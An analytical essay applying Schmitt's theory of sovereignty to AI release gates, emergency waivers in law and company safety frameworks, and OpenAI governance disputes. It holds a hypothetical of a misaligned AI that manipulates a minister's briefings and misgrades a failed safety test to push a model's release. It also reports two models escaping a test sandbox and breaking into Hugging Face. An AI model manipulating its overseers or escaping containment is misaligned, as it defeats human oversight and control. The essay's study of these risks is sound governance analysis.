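This division of power worries people who think a state should depend on nobody. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology, and reports that the Pentagon thinks it is not. Fried explains that an army sees a supplier as a weak point if it may suspend its service in a crisis on its own reading of a contract, and that the supplier's executives acquire authority that normally belongs to elected leaders and commanders. The worry is fair,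 but the supplier is still not sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because being able to refuse to help with an operation does not let it declare an emergency or tell anyone else what to do about one.

Both sides of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic claimed to act for the American people, as Conor McGlynn observed in Compact. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the president and the people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military conducts itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that some uses of AI would go against American values. He agreed that Anthropic was not a democratic body and that Congress should settle the question, but said Congress was slow and Anthropic knew best what its models could do reliably. The revolutionary governments Schmitt described also claimed to speak for a people that had never formally authorised them. Hegseth had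 the better claim, since he served an elected president, but McGlynn thinks the outcome would depend partly on whether the Pentagon could get an equally good model elsewhere.

Others expect the state to win whenever it is determined to. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that America's military defeat of Iran means that America decides who was in the right under international law, then turns to the Anthropic dispute. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* makes the claim more carefully and calls it "functional convergence under stress". It argues that Western AI companies are free to run their own affairs in ordinary times, but become as subordinate as Chinese ones once a state decides that a technology is critical to its sovereignty. This is a good, risky prediction, because it fails if a company that the state has called critical keeps refusing its demands and stays in business.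 The essay mentions that Western companies can sue, unlike Chinese ones, but gives this difference little attention.

Inside a company, the person who decides on a release may be hard to separate from the person who wants it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's framework at 75 per cent for having a clear procedure for release decisions, but only 10 per cent for having a dedicated risk committee of managers. If a model crosses a threshold, a report goes to the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Amazon's rules forbid release if the safeguards are inadequate, but its own senior leaders judge their adequacy as part of the release decision.

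An independent board would help, although it might leave the hardest question to someone else. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which plans for a single national effort to build highly capable AI, proposes a safety board modelled partly on the five-member commission that regulates American nuclear power. The board would judge whether a model is technically safe to train or deploy, but would stay out of decisions about strategic use as far as possible. This limit is sensible, because a few engineers should not decide foreign policy. But when a model is somewhat unsafe and the country badly needs it, someone has to weigh the danger against the need, and that person holds more of the power Schmitt described than the board does.

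Even a minister who wins that argument may not fully control the system she gets. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) divides control over a military AI system into six parts: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move through the system, when the model changes, what it refuses to do, who can inspect the logs, and who gives final approval. A minister could have final approval while the supplier still decides what the model refuses to do.

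### Leaders who see a crisis only through AI

The table's last column may matter most. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that a leader can keep the formal right to decide while the real power passes to whatever selects and summarises information for him. Schmitt's sovereign must recognise an exception before he can decide on it. Niu thinks he gradually loses the ability to recognise one if AI systems sort the reports and draft the replies.

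Niu's argument starts from imperial China. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse, then punished the officials who said it was a deer. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent documents began to choose which ones the emperor saw first. Ming secretaries attached a draft reply to each petition, and the emperor, who had far too many to read, usually approved it. Niu finds a modern counterpart for each. Models that learn from human approval tend to agree with their users, search systems pick the documents a user sees, and a fluent draft takes much less effort to sign than to check.

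Something similar happened with much simpler software in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where an algorithm marked some families as likely fraudsters. Officials could in theory review each file, but in practice the label was almost impossible to overcome.

The paper's statistical evidence is much weaker than its historical evidence. In data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, when a country scored higher on a United Nations index of online public services, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident there the following year. The main estimate misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and a second version that meets it uses only six of the countries. Niu admits that the data cannot show whether a government hides its failures or has fewer, and calls the exercise a test of plausibility. The index also does not measure whether any leader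 relies on AI for advice, so the central claim rests on the historical comparison.

The consequences would be worse if the system were misaligned. Suppose that one AI system summarises the intelligence on an attack, drafts the minister's options and grades the safety tests of a new model. If it favoured the new model's release for reasons of its own, it could bring that about without seizing any power, by putting the most alarming reports first, leaving out the option of waiting, and describing a failed test as borderline. The minister would sign, and every document would show that a human had decided under a valid legal power.

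It would be odd to call such a system sovereign, since nobody knowingly obeys it and the minister can still refuse. But her decision means little unless she has another way to find out what is going on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) makes the same point about AI companies, where formal human approval may not guarantee that a human made the decision. It suggests mixing deliberately flawed proposals with those from AI agents and measuring how many of the flawed ones human reviewers reject. It also recommends that companies disclose every case in which an agent made a decision they had reserved for people. Niu would add a release authority independent of the people who build and sell the model, with a record of the releases it has delayed or blocked. These proposals all take time, so a minister in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

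### AI as a power outside the law

Some writers go further and doubt that any human candidate will keep the power to decide. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is moving outside the distinction between legal and illegal. When a company copies the internet to train a model, a court can decide whether the company broke the law. But the trained system is not a legal person and punishment doesn't deter it, so Veitch thinks its autonomous actions are neither lawful nor unlawful. He expects this problem to defeat both authoritarian and democratic states.

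This is a rival to Schmitt's account, since nobody in it decides on anything. But a dam is not a legal person either, and courts still hold its owner responsible when it bursts. Likewise, a release gate binds the developer before the model has done anything, and the developer can be fined. The June 2026 letter shows that a government can get a model switched off in an evening. Veitch could answer that this works only while the model runs on its developer's machines, and that a state cannot simply recall AI it has built into its tax office and army. If so, that is a good reason to test the model beforehand.

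The Naked Punch magazine essay that treats Anthropic as sovereign over its Claude models also considers whether a model might rebel. Drawing on Benjamin, it argues that nothing in the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for Claude could stop a capable enough model from revolting. That is true of any constitution, and it does not show that a revolt is likely. Comparing the model to a rebellious subject also suggests that it had aims of its own before it was given a law, whereas Anthropic uses the document in training to shape the model's aims. One purpose of a release gate is to test whether that training worked.

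Other works discuss Schmitt more briefly. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which is largely about India, cites his definition in a survey of theories of sovereignty but focuses more on dependence on foreign technology. *A World Without Order and the Machine that Runs It*, an essay by Rachel Adams, applies his critique of liberal procedure to an AI industry that she says has long behaved as if rules were optional. She may be right, but ignoring a rule that nobody enforces takes much less power than deciding on an exception and making everyone else accept it.

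### An invented case: the minister and the hospitals

Suppose a company's new model has crossed a cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws in tests without human help. A statute bars anyone outside the company from using such a model until a regulator approves its safeguards, and approval will take another ten days. Then an attack shuts down the computers of forty hospitals. The minister wants the model that night, with its filters off, so that engineers can find the flaws before the attackers reach the next hospital.

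The statute's emergency clause lets the minister waive approval for seven days, for named hospitals, if she sends written reasons to a court within two days. But she thinks the work will take thirty days, and she wants the power companies to have the model too.

She may be right to want it. The model might find the flaws in an hour, or attackers might get hold of it with a hospital engineer's stolen password. The theories don't help decide whether she is right, but they do suggest different things to watch for.

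For Schmitt, the first seven days show little about who is sovereign, because the minister is using a power that parliament gave her. The eighth day is a better test. If a court has told her to stop, and the company and the hospitals keep using the model because she says so, he has a strong case for calling her sovereign. If the company's chief switches the model off because the seven days are over, she was not sovereign. Neither was the chief, who was only following the statute, and there may have been no sovereign.

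On Vermeule and Posner's account, a judge who reads the minister's reasons two days into the attack, with forty hospitals closed, will probably accept a thin explanation. They would expect the minister to worry more about being blamed if the model leaks than about the court, though that worry restrains her only if the public would find out. Scheppele's work suggests that government lawyers would spend the week looking for another statute, perhaps on public health or defence contracts, to cover the other twenty-three days so that nobody would have to defy the law.

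Dyzenhaus would say that law governs the emergency if the judges see the test results and the secret evidence and can set limits on the waiver, such as letting hospitals use the model for seven days but keeping it from power companies entirely. If the judges receive only a written claim that the matter is urgent, the clause is a grey hole, and the public may feel safer than it should.

Agamben's prediction takes longer to test. It would fit his theory very well if, a year later, the hospitals were running normally but had come to depend on the model, and parliament had let the minister renew the waiver for as long as there was a "heightened threat". It would count against his theory if she let the waiver lapse and the model went back to the regulator in the ordinary way.

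Niu would want to know how the minister learned about the attack. If an AI system wrote her briefing and also drafted the waiver, someone should call a hospital to confirm the attack before she signs.

### Five questions for real cases

The same questions apply to a real decision about a frontier model, whoever made it.

1. Was the gate opened or closed? A release in spite of a bad result and a ban in spite of a good one both show power over the gate, but only the release shows a safety review giving way.
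2. Who did it? The person who signed may not be the person who could make the decision hold, so it helps to know who controlled the weights and the computers, and where the information came from.
3. Under what power? The answer separates a waiver from an override, and shows whether the gate was law or only company policy.
4. With what review? A court or regulator that can see the evidence and reverse the decision counts for much more than one that merely receives notice of it.
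5. Did it end? To answer this, one needs the original reason and the date on which it stopped being true, as well as the date on which the waiver or the ban expired.

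## Written powers to waive safety review in law and company policy

Most written clauses that let someone waive a safety review concern governments' own use of AI. Very few concern the release of a frontier model, because hardly any rules outside the companies' own policies make release depend on a review.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two very different exemptions. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Nobody has to apply for this exclusion, give reasons or inform anyone, so an army can buy a targeting system without any safety review under the Act. The exclusion is limited by the word "exclusively": the Act would apply if the police later used the army's system to investigate burglaries. In practice, a government initially decides what counts as national security, but the EU's Court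 of Justice has held in other cases that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking the term.

Article 46, by contrast, is a waiver. It applies to high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or ranking emergency calls. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Suppose a flood has cut off a region, and the ambulance service wants a new call-ranking system whose assessment is unfinished. The ordinary route has five steps.

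1. Somebody sends a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.
2. The authority decides whether there are exceptional reasons. These can be public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.
3. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It can excuse the provider from finishing the procedure first, but not from building a good enough system.
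4. It authorises the system in its own country for a limited period, while the provider completes the assessment without undue delay. The article sets no number of days.
5. It informs the European Commission and the other member states, leaving out sensitive details of police operations. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and then decides, and the authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

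In a flood, even the first step may take too long. Police and civil protection authorities may therefore start using a system at once for urgent reasons of public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. Discarding predictions does little for someone whose ambulance has already gone to the wrong house because of them.

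This is close to the arrangement Bodin thought absurd, in which one body acts and another may undo it. It seems a reasonable way to handle a flood. Its weak point is the third step, because the authority has to conclude that the system meets the requirements before anyone has finished the assessment that would show it. The assessment is also a weaker check than it sounds, because the provider carries it out itself for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, apart from some biometric ones.

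Article 46 covers specific high-risk systems, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable of these, frontier models, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need an authority's approval before release, so a waiver under Article 46 would not help them.

For now, Article 46 has little to waive, even among high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, left both articles unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for listed uses such as hiring, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. A provider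 that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it afterwards without complying, unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The postponement lifts the safety gate for every provider of a listed system for sixteen months, which no authority could do under Article 46. It was ordinary legislation, with published reasons and new dates. It needed no emergency, so anyone who monitors only the emergency clauses will miss changes of this kind.

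### Chief AI officers in American agencies

The main written waiver in the United States also concerns the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment, continued monitoring, and a way for people to appeal to a human. Agencies must stop using systems that do not comply.

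Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in context and find in writing either that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, may revoke it at any time, and cannot delegate the decision. The agency must send the justification and evidence to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary as far as law and policy allow.

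The first ground is easy to defend, because a hospital should not have to switch off a working alarm while it repeats a test. The second is much looser, because the officer decides how large an impediment is unacceptable. The same memo also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the officer has to judge obstacles to a project he or she is supposed to advance. The Office of Management and Budget receives a report but does not have to consent. The number of yearly certifications is also unlimited, so a waiver can easily outlast its reason if nobody reads the summaries.

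Some systems never need a waiver. The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It also exempts pilot programmes if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, though it sets no maximum for either.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices or stop using the systems. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, some had reclassified systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others from use. Those withdrawals are decent evidence that a written gate can stop a system from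 being used. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. This looks like late paperwork rather than a sovereign decision.

Reclassification deserves more attention, because an agency needs no waiver for a use of AI that does not count as high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, advised agencies on which uses of AI in hiring are high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported that tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably are not. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, this depends on what the official does. If she reads the applicant's record and reaches her own view, the AI's summary is not a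 principal basis for the decision. If she only approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact, and the agency must follow the minimum practices or ask its chief AI officer for a waiver.

This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how carefully a busy official reads, which is hard to check. The Ming emperor in Niu's account also had the formal right to read every petition. An agency has a good reason to prefer reclassification, since the requirements for it under M-25-21 are much lighter. The budget office sees the determination only if it asks, and nobody has to renew it every year.

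*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The experts who objected had a point. There can be reasons to use a system before a test of whether it is good enough is finished, but a ban usually means that no test result would make the use acceptable. If one official can waive the ban, it becomes a requirement to get that official's permission. The officer still cannot waive a statute or the Constitution, and some of the prohibited uses may be illegal anyway.

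### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

The broadest waiver power is in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wants to eliminate include testing and certification, contracting rules, and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he called such barriers operational risks. It also reports that when something slows AI down, the SWAT team can take it to the deputy secretary.

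The only ground the memo gives for a waiver is, in effect, speed. It sets no end date and does not require the board to give reasons or tell anyone outside the department. The classified annexes may contain further rules, but the public cannot rely on them.

An older Pentagon policy, the directive on autonomous weapons as revised in 2023, has a narrower waiver. It allows the deputy secretary to waive most of the required review in cases of urgent military need, but it allows nobody to waive the legal review. Because the directive is not a statute, the board could apparently waive the legal review too under the wording of the January memo. The board could not waive the testing that Congress requires by law before a major weapons programme goes into full production.

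Hegseth justified the power by writing that the department must weigh risks "as if we were at war", and that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. Wars usually end, but a department that only acts as if it were at war can keep its wartime urgency indefinitely. This fits Agamben better than Schmitt, because nobody declares an exception and the unusual standard becomes routine. Hegseth also told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a particular model, but the general instruction requires staff to assume it of every model before the safety tests that are meant to check it.

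Two other orders in the memo limit reviews without waiving them. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them. He also wants every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier's own policy cannot block a use the law permits.

None of this governs what a company may release to the public. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 provides only a voluntary framework for such releases, with no mandatory preclearance.

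### State laws and governors

California's SB 53 has no emergency waiver and little need for one, since developers can release models without a permit. It makes some allowance for national security by letting companies redact their published safety documents to protect it and by excluding lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. More importantly, a company may change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law requires the company to follow its framework, so it can lower its own safety gate and comply by following the weaker version.

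New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that ban with duties much like California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

The powers that could matter most in a crisis are in older statutes that do not mention AI. California's governor can suspend a regulatory statute during an emergency if following it would hinder the response. SB 53 regulates companies, so the governor could presumably suspend parts of it without needing a clause in the Act that permits suspension. The legislature can end the emergency by resolution.

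The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that states should limit governors' emergency powers before anyone invokes them over AI. Legislators wrote many of these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the definitions often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Declaring an emergency may let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato worries mainly that a governor will close gates, or take over a company's machines, because the public is frightened. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity.

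Cato wants a declaration to rest on verifiable findings, perhaps by technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would have a fixed end date, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would list the powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

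The deadlines are the best part of this proposal. They resemble Ackerman's, and even a nervous judge can tell when fourteen days have passed. States also have some experience with deadlines. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The rule on findings is harder to defend. The company usually has the first and fullest information about a dangerous model, so a governor who must wait for outsiders to confirm its warning may have to wait until the damage has begun. Cato replies that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but requiring a finding before the declaration could do so. The EU's urgent route works better because the authorities may act first and must stop if they cannot justify it afterwards.

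### Company policies and the rival who goes first

Companies' safety policies contain a kind of waiver that is rare in public law. Its ground is that somebody else has already behaved worse.

OpenAI's clause is the most careful. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with comparably dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

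The last condition prevents a simple race to the bottom, because if two companies both had this clause, neither could adopt weaker safeguards than the other. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum, and a safeguard slightly better than a very bad one may still be bad. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival's conduct triggers the clause. Under the same framework, an internal safety group advises, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release. The board can review and reverse that decision, but this is a check in practice only if the directors learn of it in time.

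The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the company more discretion. It presents the company's protective measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind can decide that others have done too little without waiting for any particular event, and it does not promise to announce that decision. Internal councils review the models that reach the framework's warning thresholds.

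Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It also had an emergency clause that resembled Schmitt's exception. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain the compromises publicly as far as possible.

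By 2024 the policy's grounds for an exception had become more ordinary. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the main decisions under that version. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with a trust of outsiders who help choose the directors.

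The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause. The company would no longer hold back development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It undertook instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a company that stops may well lose its influence over the rest of the industry. But companies at the frontier are rarely far ahead of each other, so the condition for a pause will rarely be met.

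In two and a half years, a rival's recklessness went from a reason to suspend the policy in an extreme emergency to part of the policy's normal operation, without anyone needing to invoke the emergency clause. This change is the closest match to Agamben's thesis among these texts, although it happened in a company's policy rather than a state's constitution.

These clauses now have some legal effect in California. A company that lowers its safeguards risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless it does so under a clause in its published framework, in which case it is still following the framework. The fine is small for a company with revenues in the tens of billions, and a loosely worded clause lets the company avoid it.

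### The clauses side by side

The table leaves out exclusions such as Article 2(3), which apply without anyone making a decision. Anthropic's entry is a condition on pausing rather than a true waiver.

| Text | Who decides | Ground | How long | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46, ordinary route | National market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environment or key assets | A limited period, while the assessment continues | Commission and member states, which have 15 days to object |
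| AI Act, Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection authority | Urgent public security reasons, or an imminent threat to life or safety | Until the market surveillance authority rules | That authority, during or after the use |
| Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | Higher overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | No limit, with yearly certification | Budget office within 30 days, and the public in summary |
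| Department of War AI strategy | Barrier Removal Board | None stated beyond speed | None stated | None stated |
| California's emergency statute | Governor | Compliance would hinder the response | Until the governor or legislature ends the emergency | The public |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive, whom the board can reverse | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | None stated | The public |
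| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal governance bodies | Others have not adopted similar protections | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Company leadership | No significant lead over competitors | While that remains true | The public, through risk reports |

### Whether a written waiver refutes Schmitt

Most of this table fits Kelsen's view of law, since a chief AI officer who waives a test is only applying a memo. If every departure from a safety review were like that, the exception would fall within the legal order and there would be no sovereign in Schmitt's sense.

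Schmitt would object that words in the grounds column, such as "exceptional" and "unacceptable", do not define when a flood is bad enough or a delay too long. In his view, a person still makes the decision, and the clause only specifies who signs it. He made much the same complaint about Article 48.

He is right that the words are vague, but they are no vaguer than "reasonable care" in a driving case. It matters more whether someone else can review the same facts and reverse the decision. By that test, Article 46 counts clearly against Schmitt. One body requests the waiver, another decides, the Commission can overrule the decision, and the system must meet the substantive requirements throughout. M-25-21 is a greyer case, in Dyzenhaus's sense, because the officer records reasons that others may read but nobody has to approve.

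The Pentagon's board comes closest to what Schmitt described, since the same few people decide both that something is a barrier and what to do about it. But the board is not sovereign, because it cannot set aside a statute and the secretary who ordered its creation can abolish it. It is more like the commissars in Schmitt's *Dictatorship*, who had wide powers on somebody else's behalf. The secretary, or the president who can dismiss him, is a better candidate for sovereign.

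These clauses cannot settle the matter, though, because Schmitt expected that written powers would eventually fail to cover some case. As written, Article 46 does not cover a system that fails the substantive requirements, and the Pentagon's power does not extend to requirements set by statute. OpenAI's clause does not apply if the company wants to release a dangerous model before any rival has released one.

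These clauses all excuse somebody from a check, but none of them obliges anyone to hand over a model. A president who wanted to use a frontier model against its developer's wishes would have to find that power elsewhere.

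## What AI companies did when their own gates stood in the way

Most of the public evidence about how AI companies treat their own release gates concerns OpenAI. Former insiders and reporters, who had reason to look for failures, disclosed the cases from 2022 to 2024. The company itself disclosed most of those from 2026. OpenAI looks careless in the earlier cases and cautious in the later ones, but some of that change may only reflect who disclosed them.

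### A trial of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint deployment safety board to review powerful new models before the public used them. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

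Microsoft at first said that the trial had used no OpenAI model. After looking again, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out, but that claim rests on his account.

OpenAI's directors heard about it by accident. In her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

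This was an override, unless some clause that nobody has mentioned allowed Microsoft to go ahead. But there is no evidence that anyone weighed the board's review and decided to ignore it. A product team running a small trial may not have thought of it as a release. Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, who knows that he is setting a rule aside, a company can break its own rule without anyone in it deciding to.

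### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

Hagey describes two disputes over the joint board's reviews. At a meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The following year, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version, did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023.

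Both stories favour the people who removed Altman later that month, and neither has been confirmed in the way Microsoft confirmed the India test. Toner repeated the general charge on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about safety procedures. Bret Taylor, by then the chairman, answered that an outside investigation had found that Altman was not dismissed over product safety concerns. That may be true, but it does not establish what Altman told Murati.

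If Murati's version is right, Altman claimed that a lawyer had said the rule did not apply, not that he could ignore the safety board. Scheppele found governments doing something similar after 2001, when they looked for legal authority rather than announcing that they would act without it. Such a claim can work well inside a company, because a colleague will check with the lawyer only if she is suspicious and fairly senior.

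OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o in May 2024, just before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that the safety team had been given about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been tight but said the team had completed the tests. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

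The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that staff had worked 20-hour days. Anonymous sources told the paper that a later analysis found the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds. The shortened testing is much better established than this finding, since both critics and a defender of the process described it.

As far as the public record shows, nobody waived or overrode a gate in this case, because the tests took place and the model passed. But when management fixes the launch date in advance, it puts pressure on whoever reads the results, and a tester given a week will miss things they would find in a month. An outsider who saw only the paperwork would conclude that the gate had worked normally.

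### The board that could not dismiss its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company and had an undisputed right to choose the chief executive. Four of its six members voted to remove him: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

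Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about returning, then appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return with a new board. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed.

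OpenAI's directors had formal control of the company but little other power. Microsoft supplied the computers and had a licence to use the technology. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many would have lost a lot of money if the deal had collapsed. The directors also explained so little that staff had no particular reason to side with them.

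This is the best evidence in the corporate record for the prediction that the power over a gate lies with whoever can enforce a decision. But the directors lost a fight over who should run the company, not over a safety test, since no model was waiting for release. Nobody broke the law either, because employees may resign and Microsoft may hire them. The directors could even have stood firm and kept legal control, though the company would have been nearly empty and they could not have run it. Toner has said that when a colleague warned her the dismissal might destroy OpenAI, she replied that this could be consistent with its mission.

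Altman did not decide the outcome alone either. He won because the staff and Microsoft backed him, as Heller would have expected, and he had to accept terms. Neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back at once, and the law firm WilmerHale investigated the affair. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Staff who backed him in 2023 might not do so if he ordered the release of a model they thought dangerous. The fears Mills reported among employees in 2026 make that a real possibility.

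### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI later wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company that could raise money from shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets and could have sued to stop the change. On 28 October 2025, both allowed the change to proceed with conditions.

Several of those conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

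- The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the business.
- It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
- Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings and see its information but may not be one of its directors.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits.

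This moves OpenAI's gate some way from company policy towards law. The committee has no more control over the weights or the computers than the old board had, but a chief executive who defied it would now be breaking a commitment to two state law officers, who could take him to court. He would need his staff to help him break the commitment, which is a more uncomfortable request than asking them to change employers. The conditions let the committee stop a release, but management still decides first whether a model is ready.

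Nobody has seen how the arrangement works under pressure. OpenAI published three posts about its Astra model between 7 August and 1 September 2026, but it did not mention the committee in them or say who made the decisions they described.

### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI had held a model back before 2026. In July 2025 Altman announced that the company would delay its first downloadable model in years for more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

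The delays of 2026 were larger. They began with an accident in July, when two models escaped from a sandbox during a test and broke into Hugging Face. The models were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them. In its research clusters, the company stopped all work that let frontier models run code or reach the internet through tools, then examined each job before letting it resume.

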